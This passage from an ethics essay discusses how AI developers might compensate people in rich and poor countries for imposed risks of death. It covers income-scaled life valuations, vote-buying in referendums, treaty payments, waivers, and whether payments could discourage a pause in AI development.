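
VSL in B = VSL in A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^ε

Here ε is the income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. Suppose people in country A earn $80,000 a year and have a VSL of $10 million, while people in country B earn $4,000. A developer exposes everyone in both countries to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Each person in A is owed $1,000. In B the payment depends on ε:

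| Income elasticity | VSL in B | Payment for a 1 in 10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.2 million | $224 |
| 1 | $500,000 | $50 |
| 1.5 | $112,000 | $11 |

The case for paying people in B less is that $50 fully compensates them for the risk if ε is 1. It is 1.25 percent of their yearly income, as $1,000 is in A. Paying $1,000 in both countries would leave people in A no better or worse off, but people in B would gain a great deal. A government in B that used A's VSL for its own safety rules might also spend so much on road barriers that it had too little left for vaccines.

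That last point is a good reason for a poor country to use its own VSL when it spends its own money, but it doesn't justify a foreign developer using that VSL. The developer would be imposing the same 1 in 10,000 chance of death on a woman in each country, and it would pay the woman in B less only because she is poor. Nozick's complaint about full compensation applies here too, because a price of $50 may leave nearly all the gain with the company, just as paying $20 for a month on a ward left nearly all the gain with the drug company.

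An equal payment would also do more good in B. If each doubling of income makes a person better off by the same amount, an extra $1,000 is worth about 18 times as much to someone earning $4,000 as to someone earning $80,000.

If each country has 100 million people, payments based on income cost the developer $105 billion. Dividing that sum equally would give everyone $525, which is too little to compensate anyone in A, the richer country. Paying everyone $1,000 would fully compensate both groups but cost $200 billion. A developer that owes each person at least her own price, and wants to pay equally for equal risks, has to pay the larger sum.

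Prices based on income also give companies a financial incentive to move dangerous activities to poorer countries, an incentive that equal prices would remove. If an activity endangers only the people nearby, moving it from A to B cuts the bill by 95 percent. An AI developer couldn't save money this way on extinction risk, because its work exposes both countries wherever it is done. It could with smaller dangers, for example by choosing B as the first place to test an AI system that runs a power grid.

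### When money buys a vote, a treaty or a waiver

If a developer exposes everyone to a risk and pays everyone for it regardless of what they do, the payment doesn't induce anyone to accept the risk. The woman in B doesn't have to agree to anything, so the money can't distort her judgment or overcome her objections. She could spend it on a campaign against the company. The worries about free choice apply only when she has to give something in return for the money.

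Suppose a country of several million voters holds a referendum on allowing a project with a 1 percent risk of extinction, and any single vote has a 1 in a million chance of deciding the result. If a life is valued at $10 million, the project costs each person $100,000 in expected harm. If the developer pays $50 to each person who votes yes, a voter gains by accepting, because her yes vote adds only about 10 cents of expected harm to herself. If everyone reasons the same way, the whole country accepts a $100,000 risk for $50 each. This can happen without anyone being threatened or having their judgment distorted, because each voter sells a risk that falls almost entirely on other people.

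Laws against buying votes forbid that payment. A referendum could lawfully offer everyone $50 if the project passes, however each person votes. Her vote would then be as unlikely to bring her the $50 as to bring her the $100,000 risk, so she would have good reason to vote no. But if the offer were $200,000, people in A would have reason to vote yes, and some who thought the project wrong might feel unable to turn down the money. Al and colleagues' worry about irresistible offers applies to these voters.

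No independent body yet approves the risk from AI before anyone offers money, so Emanuel's answer that a board has already screened out unreasonable risks doesn't apply. A regulator could first decide whether the project is acceptable without counting the payment, and allow a vote only if it is. At a 10 percent risk of death, all three of Emanuel's conditions could easily be met.

A treaty raises a different problem, because the people who sign don't bear most of the risk. Suppose developers offer $1 billion to the government of a country like B, with 10 million people, to sign an agreement allowing their work to continue. At a VSL of $500,000, a 1 percent risk costs the citizens $5,000 each, or $50 billion altogether. The payment is 2 percent of that, and officials may keep it. But if the project would go ahead without the government's signature, the citizens face the same risk either way,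 and $1 billion is better than nothing.

*Undue Inducement and Disparate Impact* proposes a test for medical research that fits such deals better than Emanuel's. Under this test, an inducement is undue if it leads a protected group to enroll in disproportionate numbers, even if each person chose well. If only poor countries signed the AI treaty, a similar test would count against the treaty, and no one would have to prove that a particular government was bribed or confused.

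A developer could also ask each person to sign a waiver. Whether this is coercive depends on whether the developer already owes her money. If it doesn't, $1,000 for her signature is an ordinary offer, since she can decline and be no worse off than before. But if McCarthy is right that the developer owes her compensation for the risk, refusing to pay the $1,000 unless she signs would threaten to deprive her of money she is entitled to. For a woman who lives on $4,000 a year and may have no practical way to sue, that can meet both parts of Wertheimer's test.

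Someone who is paid to waive claims for extinction gives up nothing, because nobody could ever bring such a claim, but waiving claims for an AI-assisted pandemic could cost her family the compensation for her death. Poor people would be the most likely to sign, because they need the money soonest. A regulator could prevent families from losing compensation this way by allowing developers to ask only for extinction waivers, or for none.

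### Whether refusing to pay protects the poor

When an ethics board caps the pay for a risky trial, some poor people stay out, losing the money but avoiding the risks. If, to protect poor people from temptation, a government refused to pay them for AI risk, they would bear the same risk and receive nothing. So the objection that withholding payment protects the poor less than paying them is much stronger for AI than for medical research, where it is already serious.

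The best reply is that payments, like shares in Sanders's fund, could turn people against a pause in development. Suppose developers pay everyone $1,000 a year for as long as a yearly 1 in 10,000 risk continues. A woman in B would have accepted $50 a year, so a pause that ended the risk would leave her about $950 a year worse off. If her government opposed the pause for that reason, it would also prolong the risk for children, who can't decide for themselves.

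This is a reason to pay her in two parts, not to pay her nothing. The first $50 compensates her for the risk and can stop when the risk does. The other $950 could continue after the danger ended, so that she would lose nothing by supporting a pause. But a payment that no longer depends on the risk is a share in AI's gains, and developers could fairly ask why she is entitled to it.
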